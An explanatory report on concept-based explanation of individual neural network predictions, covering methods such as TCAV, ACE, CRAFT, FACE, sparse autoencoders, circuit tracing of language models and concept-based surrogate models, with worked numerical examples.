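# Explaining individual neural network predictions with human-understandable concepts

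## What it means to explain one prediction with concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that a person can recognise and name, such as a bed in a photograph, a striped chest on a bird or a complaint about service in a restaurant review. The network receives only a grid of pixel values or a string of word codes, and it computes its output in millions or billions of arithmetic steps that nobody can follow by reading them. Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make such outputs understandable. Most work in this branch concerns networks that classify images.

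A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A scene classifier, for example, assigns a photograph to a class such as "bedroom", "kitchen" or "airport". It computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, which can be any real number, and then converts the logits into probabilities. When the task is to decide whether a single class applies, the conversion is usually the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the logit grows and 0 as it falls. Many explanations target the logit rather than the probability, because a logit is often a plain sum, which can be divided among its terms.

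A network turns an input into logits through a series of layers, and the numbers computed at each intermediate layer are an internal representation of the input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h, the first part, turns the input x into an internal representation, and g, the second part, turns that representation into the output. The researcher chooses the layer at which to split the network. Many split it just before the last layer, because g is then only a weighted sum. Earlier layers tend to encode simpler things, such as edges and textures.

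### From heatmaps to concepts

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually explained a single prediction by identifying the parts of the input that mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME greys out patches of an image, or drops words from a text, and records how the output changes to find the patches or words with the most influence. They tested it on a deliberately flawed classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the highlighted patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Other methods produce a heatmap that colours each region of the image by its influence on the output.

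The snow case flatters the approach. When the ground lights up and the dog does not, anyone can supply the missing word. Often the word is harder to find. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a heatmap for a photograph that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The bright region is the bird's head, in particular a black eye and a red stripe. That leaves open whether colour or shape was decisive, and how much the head counted against the feathers. When they separated the influence of the network's individual internal channels, the most relevant property for this prediction turned out to be a dotted texture, which lay mostly on the bird's body. (The name "dots" was their own reading of example images, a step that any method of this type needs somewhere.)

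Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measured this problem in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks on photographs with a caption printed in the image, then tested them on photographs without captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at heatmaps and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study covered only two heatmap methods and a deliberately unusual task, so it doesn't show that all heatmaps fail, but it does show that readers can interpret a bright region as whatever they expected to see.

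*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) popularized this wording of the complaint: heatmaps show where the model looks but not what it sees there. In its example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". Concept analysis traced the label to "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in pictures of people with shovels.

Methods for answering the "what" question appeared at about the same time as the complaint. *Network Dissection* (2017) matched individual internal units to labelled visual concepts and found object detectors inside networks trained to recognise scenes. Kim and colleagues' own method, TCAV, published in 2018, let a user choose a concept and test how strongly a class depended on it. Researchers still use heatmaps. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) compares CRAFT with the heatmap method Grad-CAM, and CRAFT uses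 Grad-CAM to show where in the image each concept lies.

### Concepts, scores and directions

Researchers have never fully agreed on what a concept is. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) thought a precise definition was too hard, so *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* lists conditions instead. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, resemble one another, and matter to the prediction. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) counts any notion that natural language can describe. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also includes clusters of similar samples that a network has formed by itself, whether or not a person can name them afterwards. This report uses a stricter definition, in which a concept is a property of an input that a person can recognise and name.

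Kůr and colleagues formalize a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent and 1 means it is fully present. In practice, this number must be estimated, and the estimate, called the concept score, can be wrong.

Concept scores are often computed using a concept direction, also known as a concept activation vector. To find one, Kim and colleagues start with a set of images that show the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random images. They run both sets through the network, record each image's internal representation at a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the separating boundary, and moving along it makes a representation more like those of striped things. To score a new image with internal representation r, one computes w · r + b, where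 w is the concept direction and b is a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For some concepts, 30 example images were enough. Because even a random set of images yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose results are unstable.

Such an explanation is post hoc, meaning that someone produces it after training without changing the network. The alternative is to design the network around concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concept scores and then computes its output from them.

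### One photograph or a whole class

TCAV describes how a network treats a class, rather than explaining a single prediction. Its score for "stripes" and "zebra" is the fraction of zebra photographs for which a small push along the stripes direction would raise the zebra logit. An instance-level explanation concerns the output for one input, and a concept that matters for the class may not matter for that input. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" in one network was the players' jerseys, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected had a jersey in them. This finding does not help explain the network's output for a photograph of a ball on an empty court.

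Kim and colleagues saw the class-level view as an advantage, because explanations of two photographs from the same class may contradict each other and leave the user trusting neither. That worry is reasonable for someone auditing a model, but a class-level explanation is less useful to the loan applicant described in *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), who has just received a rejection from a credit-scoring system and wants to know why.

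### A bedroom in three formats

Suppose a scene classifier computes its logit for "bedroom" from three concept scores:

logit = 3(bed) + 1(lamp) − 2(sink) − 1.5

For one photograph, the concept scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying each score by its weight gives that concept's contribution, which is the share of this output that the explanation attributes to the concept.

| | Score in the photograph | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution |
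|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Lamp | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sink | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Logit | | | 1.6 |

A logit of 1.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. Setting the bed score to 0 and leaving the other scores unchanged lowers the logit to −1.1 and the probability to about 0.25. Setting the lamp score to 0 instead lowers the probability only to about 0.73.

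The bed's weight of 3 is fixed for the class, but its contribution depends on the photograph and is zero when there is no bed. A method that measures how the logit would respond to slightly more bed therefore gives a different answer from one that measures how much the bed in the picture added to the logit. Published explanations use both kinds of method.

Real explanations in this format get long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a 37-concept explanation of a scene classifier's "bedroom" output. Bed has a weight of +4.2 and sink −0.6, as expected, but sky has a weight of +1.3, which few people would have guessed.

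The same classifier can also be written as a rule. If scores of 0.5 or more count as "present" and lower scores as "absent", three concepts allow eight combinations, and the logit is positive for exactly those that satisfy "bed and (lamp or no sink)". The rule shows directly that a sink overrules a bed unless there is also a lamp, which readers would otherwise have to work out from the weights. It also gives short reasons for the prediction on the single photograph. A bed and a lamp are enough for "bedroom" whether or not there is a sink, and a bed and no sink are enough whether or not there is a lamp. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) formally defines such reasons as minimal sets of concepts that guarantee the prediction if they stay unchanged. It pairs them with the sets whose change would overturn the prediction, which here are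 the bed alone, or the lamp and the sink together. The number of steps needed to check these guarantees can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, and 37 concepts already allow about 137 billion combinations.

The rule omits the size of each concept's score and how much each concept contributes to the prediction. In a photograph with scores of 0.5 for bed, 0.5 for lamp and 0.4 for sink, the rule gives "bedroom", but the logit is −0.3, so the classifier leans against "bedroom". The only sign in the rule that the bed matters far more than the lamp in the first photograph is that every qualifying combination includes a bed.

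A decision tree arranges the same conditions as a series of questions. The first is whether there is a bed. If there isn't, the output is "not bedroom". If there is, the next question is whether there is a sink. Without a sink, the output is "bedroom", and with one, it depends on the lamp. The first photograph needs only the first two questions. This makes the tree easy to follow, but the order of the questions can mislead. If the lamp question came before the sink question, the output for each of the eight combinations would stay the same, but the reason for the first photograph would change from "bed and no sink" to "bed and lamp". Nothing in the weighted sum favours either order.

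### Where the views part

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness, complexity and usefulness, and an explanation that does well on one may do poorly on another. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network computes. Complexity is how much a reader must take in, which can be counted in concepts, rule terms or tree splits. Usefulness is the explanation's measured effect on how well people perform tasks such as predicting the model's output or making correct decisions.

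Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that simplifying an explanation inevitably makes it less faithful. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the system's help, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works.

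The bedroom example leaves out the hardest part of the subject because its formula is the classifier. An ordinary network contains no step that multiplies a bed score by 3, and researchers disagree about where such a formula should come from, or whether a formula is the right goal.

One way to explain a prediction with concepts is to break down the network's own computation. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this for a "living room" prediction, crediting 24.8% of the score to wall and 9.3% to sofa, while 40.2% was not explained by any concept. Another way is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict the network's outputs from concepts without examining its internals. Ramaswamy and colleagues' list of 37 weights comes from a surrogate, so it shows which concepts correlate with the output, but those concepts may not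 cause it. People who prefer to build concepts into the network hope to avoid both the unexplained remainder and the uncertainty about causes by making the output depend on concept scores, though Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim of built-in interpretability needs checking like any other.

Some methods explain a prediction with a rule or a decision tree so that a person can check the reasoning line by line. Researchers can extract the rule or tree from an existing network or design the network to produce it. Finally, one can test a concept by changing the input, for example by removing the bed from a photograph and running the network again. This approach is the closest to an ordinary experiment, but it is hard to change one concept in a photograph without changing others, and removing the bed will probably require altering the pillows too.

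## Splitting the trained network's own computation into concepts

Most of the networks people want explained are already in use. Kim and colleagues point out that switching to a model designed to be interpretable can be costly for someone whose current model performs well. A post hoc explanation doesn't require switching and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It also lets an analyst ask about concepts that nobody had in mind during training.

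An existing network may also rely on concepts that its makers would never have chosen, and finding them requires looking inside it. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" mattered a great deal to the "apron" class of a widely used image classifier, although gender was not among its classes. They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. At level 1 the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised them said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

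In both cases someone had to propose the concept first. Ghorbani and colleagues object that people may fail to think of the right concepts, so their method, ACE, looks for them without any labels. ACE found the basketball jerseys this way. For the class "carousel", it ranked the lights above the seats, a result so odd that people were unlikely to look for it. Fel and colleagues make a related choice in CRAFT, which gathers images by the class the network predicted rather than by what they actually show. It can therefore include the astronaut, which an analyst who studied only correctly classified shovels would leave out.

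### Finding the concepts

ACE cuts 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, runs each segment through the network, and groups the segments whose internal representations lie close together. After discarding outliers, it treats each group as a concept. The groups are coherent. When thirty people had to pick the odd one out of six segments, they were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But a segment either belongs to a group or doesn't, so ACE can't record that a patch shows a lot of one concept and a little of another. Discarding segments also makes it hard to work out how much of the network's prediction the concepts account for.

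Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the grouping with matrix factorisation. Their method, ICE, and the later CRAFT share the same core. One runs many images of a class through the network as far as a chosen layer and records each image's internal representation there, which researchers call its activation. These activations become the rows of a matrix A. The next step is to find two smaller matrices, S and D, whose product comes close to A:

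minimise ½‖A − SD‖², with no negative numbers in S or D

Each row of D is a concept direction, and each row of S holds one image's concept scores, which here are zero or greater. The double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of A and SD, which is called the reconstruction loss. This loss depends only on how well the concepts rebuild the activations, not on the network's output.

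Excluding negative numbers suits networks whose activations are never negative, as is common in image classifiers. An image then cannot contain a negative amount of a concept, and no concept can cancel part of another. As a result, the directions tend to correspond to parts, such as an eye or a patch of fur.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that other ways of finding concepts solve the same problem under different constraints. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) restates this result. Clustering allows each activation only one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data, requires the directions to be at right angles but allows negative scores. The table compares the methods on the last layer of ResNet50, a common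 image classifier.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Instability | Concepts that people matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.08 | 66% |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 38% |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.14 | 74% |

The first two columns come from Fel, Boutin and colleagues. Instability is how much the directions change when extracted from different subsets of the images, and lower is better. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues, who showed online participants a highlighted region of an image and asked which of five concepts it belonged to, so guessing would score 20%. They excluded anyone who scored below that. PCA reconstructs the activations best, but its concepts are the hardest for people to recognise. Participants recognised concepts from non-negative factorisation more accurately than those from PCA in all three of the experiment's set-ups, but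 the lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one.

A reconstruction error of 0.57 is large, because it means the part of the activation that the concepts miss is more than half as long as the activation itself. But much of the missing part doesn't seem to affect which class the network chooses. When Zhang and colleagues used 30 or more concepts per class and fed the reconstructions back into the rest of the network, accuracy fell by only 2 to 5%.

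CRAFT uses random rectangular crops instead of segments, because ACE has to fill in the space around each segment and the filler can distort the network's response. To score a new image, CRAFT keeps D fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the image's activation. Both methods produce a direction and a handful of image regions that score highly on it. A person still has to look at those regions and name the concept, and may choose the wrong name.

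### Dividing one logit among the concepts

Suppose that an image has the activation (4, 2), where a real one would have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and that the factorisation has found the concept directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Since

(4, 2) = 2(1, 0) + 2(1, 1),

both concepts have a score of 2. Suppose also that the network's last layer computes the logit for a class with the weights 0.5 and −0.25. The logit is then 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5.

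Applying the same weights to each concept's part of the activation gives that concept's contribution to the logit. The first concept's part is (2, 0), which contributes 1.0. The second concept's part is (2, 2), which contributes 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two contributions sum to the logit of 1.5. If the layer also adds a constant, the explanation lists it separately, as in the bedroom example.

One can use a concept direction on a single image without any factorisation, by computing how fast the logit would rise if the activation moved slightly along that direction. TCAV computes this rate for each image in a class and counts how often it is positive. For the second concept in the example, the rate is 0.25 for every image, and multiplying it by this image's score of 2 again gives the contribution of 0.5.

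Fel, Boutin and colleagues used such image-by-image numbers to study ResNet50's mistakes. In a photograph of an orange that the network had labelled "lemon", the leading concept was the texture of the peel, as it was in 90% of the images in the lemon class. The network also labelled a cathedral roof "lemon", but because of its wedge shape. A class-level ranking would have put peel texture first for the roof as well.

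It may also be useful to know where in the image a concept lies. ICE factorises the activation at each position of a coarse grid laid over the image, so it has a score for every position and can highlight those with high scores. CRAFT averages over the positions first and has to recover the location afterwards. It finds a new image's scores by a search, so no formula gives the dependence of a score on a pixel. CRAFT therefore uses the implicit function theorem. The best scores satisfy certain equations and must still satisfy them after a tiny change in the activation, which determines how the scores change. Ordinary calculus then links the activation to the pixels. This gives a separate heatmap for each concept, so a photograph classified as "chain saw" can have one map for the engine and another for the blade.

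### When the parts do not add up

The division above is exact because the last layer is a weighted sum, but it no longer works earlier in the network. For example, the layers after the split might add the two numbers of the activation, subtract 4, and replace a negative result with 0. The output for (4, 2) is then 2. Removing the first concept changes the activation to (2, 2), and removing the second changes it to (2, 0). The output is 0 in both cases, so each concept seems to account for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 4 although the output is only 2.

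Different rules for dividing the output of 2 fairly give different answers. Shapley values, from game theory, average each concept's contribution over all the orders in which the concepts could be added, and give each concept 1. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each concept as all the scores grow together from zero, and gives 0.67 to the first concept and 1.33 to the second. If the output were a weighted sum of the concept scores, both methods would give the same answer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, Integrated Gradients and three other common methods all rank the concepts in the best possible order for tests that remove or restore concepts one by one.

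CRAFT measures a concept's importance by its total Sobol index, which also works at earlier layers. It multiplies the concept scores by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the output varies. The index is the share of that variation that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. In the example with contributions of 1.0 and 0.5, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2, because variance depends on the square of each contribution. A contribution of −0.5 would also have an index of 0.2, so the index can rank concepts but doesn't show whether a concept raised or lowered the logit.

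Explanations can be exact at the last layer, but the concepts there may be harder to tell apart. A classifier has to represent all the images of a class similarly by the end, which can merge separate concepts. When a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts. Participants who were asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept chose the sub-concept about three times in four. In a separate odd-one-out test, laypeople were correct more often with sub-concepts (67%) than with the original concepts (61%). Machine-learning experts also did better with sub-concepts, but their gain could have been due to chance.

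Reconstruction error causes problems even at the last layer. Suppose another image has the activation (1, 3), which no non-negative mixture of (1, 0) and (1, 1) can produce. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes the activations that a set of concepts can express as a cone, and (1, 3) lies outside this one. The closest point in the cone is (2, 2), made from 0 of the first concept and 2 of the second. Their contributions are 0 and 0.5, so the explanation suggests that the image leans towards the class, but the network's logit is −0.25. The missing −0.75 comes from the leftover part of the activation, (−1, 1). The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper includes a term for this leftover, and an explanation that omits the term can get the direction of the prediction wrong.

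Even when there is no error, different sets of concepts can fit the same activation. The activation (4, 2) also equals 4(1, 0) + 2(0, 1). With these directions the contributions are 2.0 and −0.5, which again add up to 1.5. Both concepts raise the logit in the first decomposition, but one lowers it in the second. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such factorisations are generally not unique, and the usual procedure finds a solution that small changes can't improve, though a better one may exist. The contributions must add up correctly, but that doesn't show that the network uses these concepts rather than others that would add up just as well.

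### Keeping the prediction intact

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, address the reconstruction error. Ordinary factorisation treats all errors of the same size alike, although an error in a direction to which the last layer is sensitive does much more damage than one that the layer ignores. Their method adds a second term to the objective:

½‖A − SD‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the set of class probabilities that the network computes from the original activation, and q is the set it computes from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all classes. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

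The extra term helps reconstructions keep the network's original predictions. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 classifier had labelled correctly and ran its last layer on the reconstructions. For the class "train", only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions kept the right label, while all of FACE's did, for this class and every other. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average divergence fell from 0.240 with CRAFT to 0.220 with FACE for ResNet-34, and from 0.400 to 0.221 for a smaller network, MobileNetV2. They also removed the most important concepts one by one and gave a higher score the faster accuracy fell. For ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.89, CRAFT 0.75 and ICE 0.48.

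The ResNet-34 improvement in divergence is small, and FACE had an advantage because it is the only method that trains on this measure. A divergence of 0.22 is also not especially close to zero. Pinsker's inequality, which Bhusal and colleagues cite as their guarantee, limits the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, across all classes, to the square root of twice the divergence. For 0.22, that limit is about 0.66, where the largest possible total is 2. Their averages also cover only images that the network classified correctly, so they don't show how well the method explains mistakes.

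On ImageNet, giving the second term a weight λ of 1,000 or more made the explanations less faithful. FACE's concepts can also be less intuitive than CRAFT's. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the face. That may be right, but they did not test whether people can recognise FACE's concepts. FACE also extracts concepts one class at a time, and so far it works only with convolutional networks, an older design for image classifiers.

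### Whether the concepts are enough

A list of important concepts can still lack a decisive one. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, give an extreme case, a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, then someone who knows all of them but one can do no better than toss a coin. Their completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available:

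completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

To find the accuracy from the concept scores, they train a small extra network that turns the scores back into an activation, and pass this activation through the unchanged later layers of the original. They learn the concepts with a training objective that rewards concepts from which the later layers can recover the right label. The objective also rewards concepts that lie close to the image patches or phrases most like them, and penalizes concepts that resemble each other. In a test on artificial images, where only 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels, participants identified all 5 from the examples for each concept, compared with 3 from ACE's examples.

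Yeh and colleagues also applied the method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% if guessing is right half the time.

To divide the credit among the concepts, they use Shapley values, and they call the result ConceptSHAP. For concept i among m concepts,

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |T| − 1)! |T|! / m!] × [η(T with i) − η(T)],

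where η is the completeness score and the sum runs over every set T of the other concepts. In words, one adds the concepts one at a time, notes how much completeness rises when concept i joins, and averages this over all possible orders. The shares should add up to the total completeness, and a concept that never makes a difference gets zero. Four concepts form only 16 sets. The 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in a collection of animal photographs form about nine quadrillion, so at that size one can only estimate the values.

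The film reviews show why these shares don't explain a single prediction. One concept covered blunt condemnation, with words like "worst" and "awful", and had a share of 0.280. Another covered milder negative phrasing, with words like "not" and "too", and had a larger share, 0.306. Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review. The blunt phrases lowered the average score for "positive" from 0.52 to 0.10, and the mild ones only to 0.36. They guess that the milder concept catches weakly negative reviews that the blunt one misses, which makes it useful across the whole collection. Someone who wants to understand the prediction for one scathing review would need to know what moved that review's score. Shapley values can also be used for this, if one applies the formula to a single logit instead of to completeness, as in the example where each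 concept received 1.

High completeness is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures how often predictions made from the concepts match the correct labels, not how often they match the network's predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the part of the score that depends on the concept reflects only how strongly the predictions lean toward one answer when the concept is present and when it is absent. A concept could therefore score well just because it tends to occur with the real cause. The paper also notes that training the extra network can take a long time.

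### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT usually look for a few dozen concepts within one class. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands or millions across all the data at once. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into a long list of scores s, and the decoder multiplies the scores by concept directions D to rebuild the activation. A common training objective is

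‖a − sD‖² + λ Σ sᵢ,

with all scores at 0 or above. The first term is the reconstruction loss again. The second is a sparsity loss, which pushes most of the scores to zero, so that only a few concepts are active for any one input. Raising λ shortens the explanation and makes the reconstruction worse. Some versions drop the second term and simply allow at most K scores above zero.

The number of directions can exceed the number of entries in the activation. This matters because many researchers believe that networks store more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units, which is called superposition. If so, a single unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things, but a direction may still correspond to just one. Once the autoencoder is ready, a logit at the last layer can be divided as before, with the same leftover term for whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.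 Concepts that change between training runs would be of little use as explanations, so *Archetypal SAE* (2025) aims for a more stable set in large vision models.

### Tracing one output of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Explaining one output therefore means explaining one token. Concepts in the last layer are of limited help, because they may represent little more than "about to write this word". Finding what led to such a concept requires tracing the computation back through the earlier layers.

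Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's learned units, or features, serve as the concepts. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The training objective has the two familiar terms, a squared reconstruction error summed over the layers and a penalty on the number and strength of active features.

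With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a stand-in that differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each text they study. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as separate error terms, and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly for that text, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

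effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

This is the same calculation as score times weight in the two-concept example, repeated for every connection between features. The results form an attribution graph, whose arrows lead from the words of the text through the features to the logit.

In one example, the text was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The graph contained three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Along each path, features for the word activated features for writing its first letter in the right position in the acronym, which activated features for writing "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was in the middle of an acronym that began with N.

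That description is a person's summary of a much larger graph. About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short text can produce millions of arrows. An automatic pruning step removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers then group similar features and name the groups by hand.

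The exact match in output also doesn't show that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee it either way. An error term has no arrows leading into it, so the graph doesn't explain that part of the computation. To check the rest, Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features inside the original model. Other features and the output generally changed as the graph predicted, with some deviations.

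In May 2025 Anthropic released software that builds these graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. One known gap was that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so it records what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no effect on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspected that its influence ran through the attention patterns, where the graph couldn't show it. In July, Kamath and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, introduced a way to break down the attention computations as well.

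## Training a second model to imitate the network through concepts

Anthropic's tracing tools need a model's weights, and factorisation needs its activations. A shop that rents a fraud detector from another company may have neither, but it can still submit transactions and record the scores. With enough of these pairs, it can train a surrogate model that computes nearly the same scores from concepts. The surrogate's concepts and weights then serve as the explanation.

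The original model doesn't have to be a neural network either. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) compared three fraud detectors on an online retailer's transactions, each set to raise a false alarm on 5% of legitimate transactions. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, caught 68.3% of the frauds. A neural network caught 65.6%, and a network designed around concepts caught 60.6%. A surrogate lets the retailer keep the boosted trees and still get explanations in terms of concepts.

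The concepts can also come from the people who will read the explanations. Here those people were fraud analysts, and the six concepts were good customer history, high-speed ordering, and suspicious deliveries, devices, emails and items. Nothing inside the boosted trees has to correspond to any of these. (Imitation isn't the only option for a closed model, since *OCCAM* (2026) explains image classifiers by changing the picture and recording the new scores.)

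### Predicting the concepts and the score together

ConceptDistil has two parts, which both take the transaction as input. A concept model gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and a second network gives each concept a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The surrogate's fraud score is the sum of the concept scores, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are only three concepts, and a transaction scores 0.8 for suspicious device, 0.3 for suspicious email and 0.1 for good customer history, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The contributions are 0.56, 0.06 and 0.01, so the fraud score is 0.63.

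Bento and colleagues train both parts with one objective:

λ · (imitation loss) + (1 − λ) · (concept loss)

Both losses are cross-entropies. For a prediction p and a target t, the cross-entropy is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals t. In the imitation loss, t is the original model's score for the transaction, whether or not that score was right. In the concept loss, t is the label for one concept, and the cross-entropy is averaged over all six concepts. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. In a trial of about 400 surrogates, values near 1 gave close imitation but poor concept predictions, values near 0 did the reverse, and values around 0.5 gave the best compromises.

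Concept labels are expensive, so the analysts labelled only 2,643 transactions. Simpler models, trained on 1,934 of these, then labelled the 460,000 transactions used to train the surrogates. The test covered 107,000 transactions of the kind the retailer's earlier system had been least certain about.

| | Closeness to boosted trees | Closeness to neural network | Concept ranking (trees / network) |
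|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator without concepts | 93.3% | 98.4% | – |
| ConceptDistil, parts trained together | 91.4% | 97.1% | 76.4% / 77.2% |
| ConceptDistil, concept model trained first | 88.1% | 94.7% | 78.1% / 78.1% |

Closeness is 100% minus the average difference between the two models' scores. Bento and colleagues call it fidelity, but fidelity usually means the share of inputs on which a surrogate predicts the same class as the original. Closeness can be high even when a surrogate imitates the original poorly. If all of the original's scores lay within 0.1 of 0.3, a surrogate that always output 0.3 would reach at least 90%. The last column shows how often the concept model scores a transaction with a given concept higher than one without it, measured on 506 transactions labelled by the analysts, where guessing would give 50%.

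When its parts are trained together, a second model that goes through concepts matches the network only one or two points less closely than one that doesn't. But its concept predictions get slightly worse, because the imitation loss moves them away from their labels. Training the concept model first prevents this, but the second model then matches the network less closely.

The weights are a bigger problem. Since they can't be negative, a good customer history can lower the fraud score only by taking weight away from concepts with higher scores. The network that sets the weights also takes the whole transaction as input. If one concept scores 0.8 and another 0.1, the network can produce almost any fraud score in between by shifting weight from one to the other, using information that has nothing to do with either. A closeness of 91.4% therefore doesn't show that the six concepts capture what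 the boosted trees respond to.

### When a few concepts take all the weight

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, had already used weights that change with the input to explain image classifiers. Their explainer approximates the network's score ŷ for an image I as

ŷ ≈ α₁(I) · y₁ + α₂(I) · y₂ + … + αₙ(I) · yₙ + b,

where yᵢ is the strength with which concept i appears, αᵢ(I) is its weight for this image and b is a constant. A separate 152-layer network computes the weights. The reason for letting them vary is that a classifier might recognise a standing bird mainly by its head and a flying one more by its wings.

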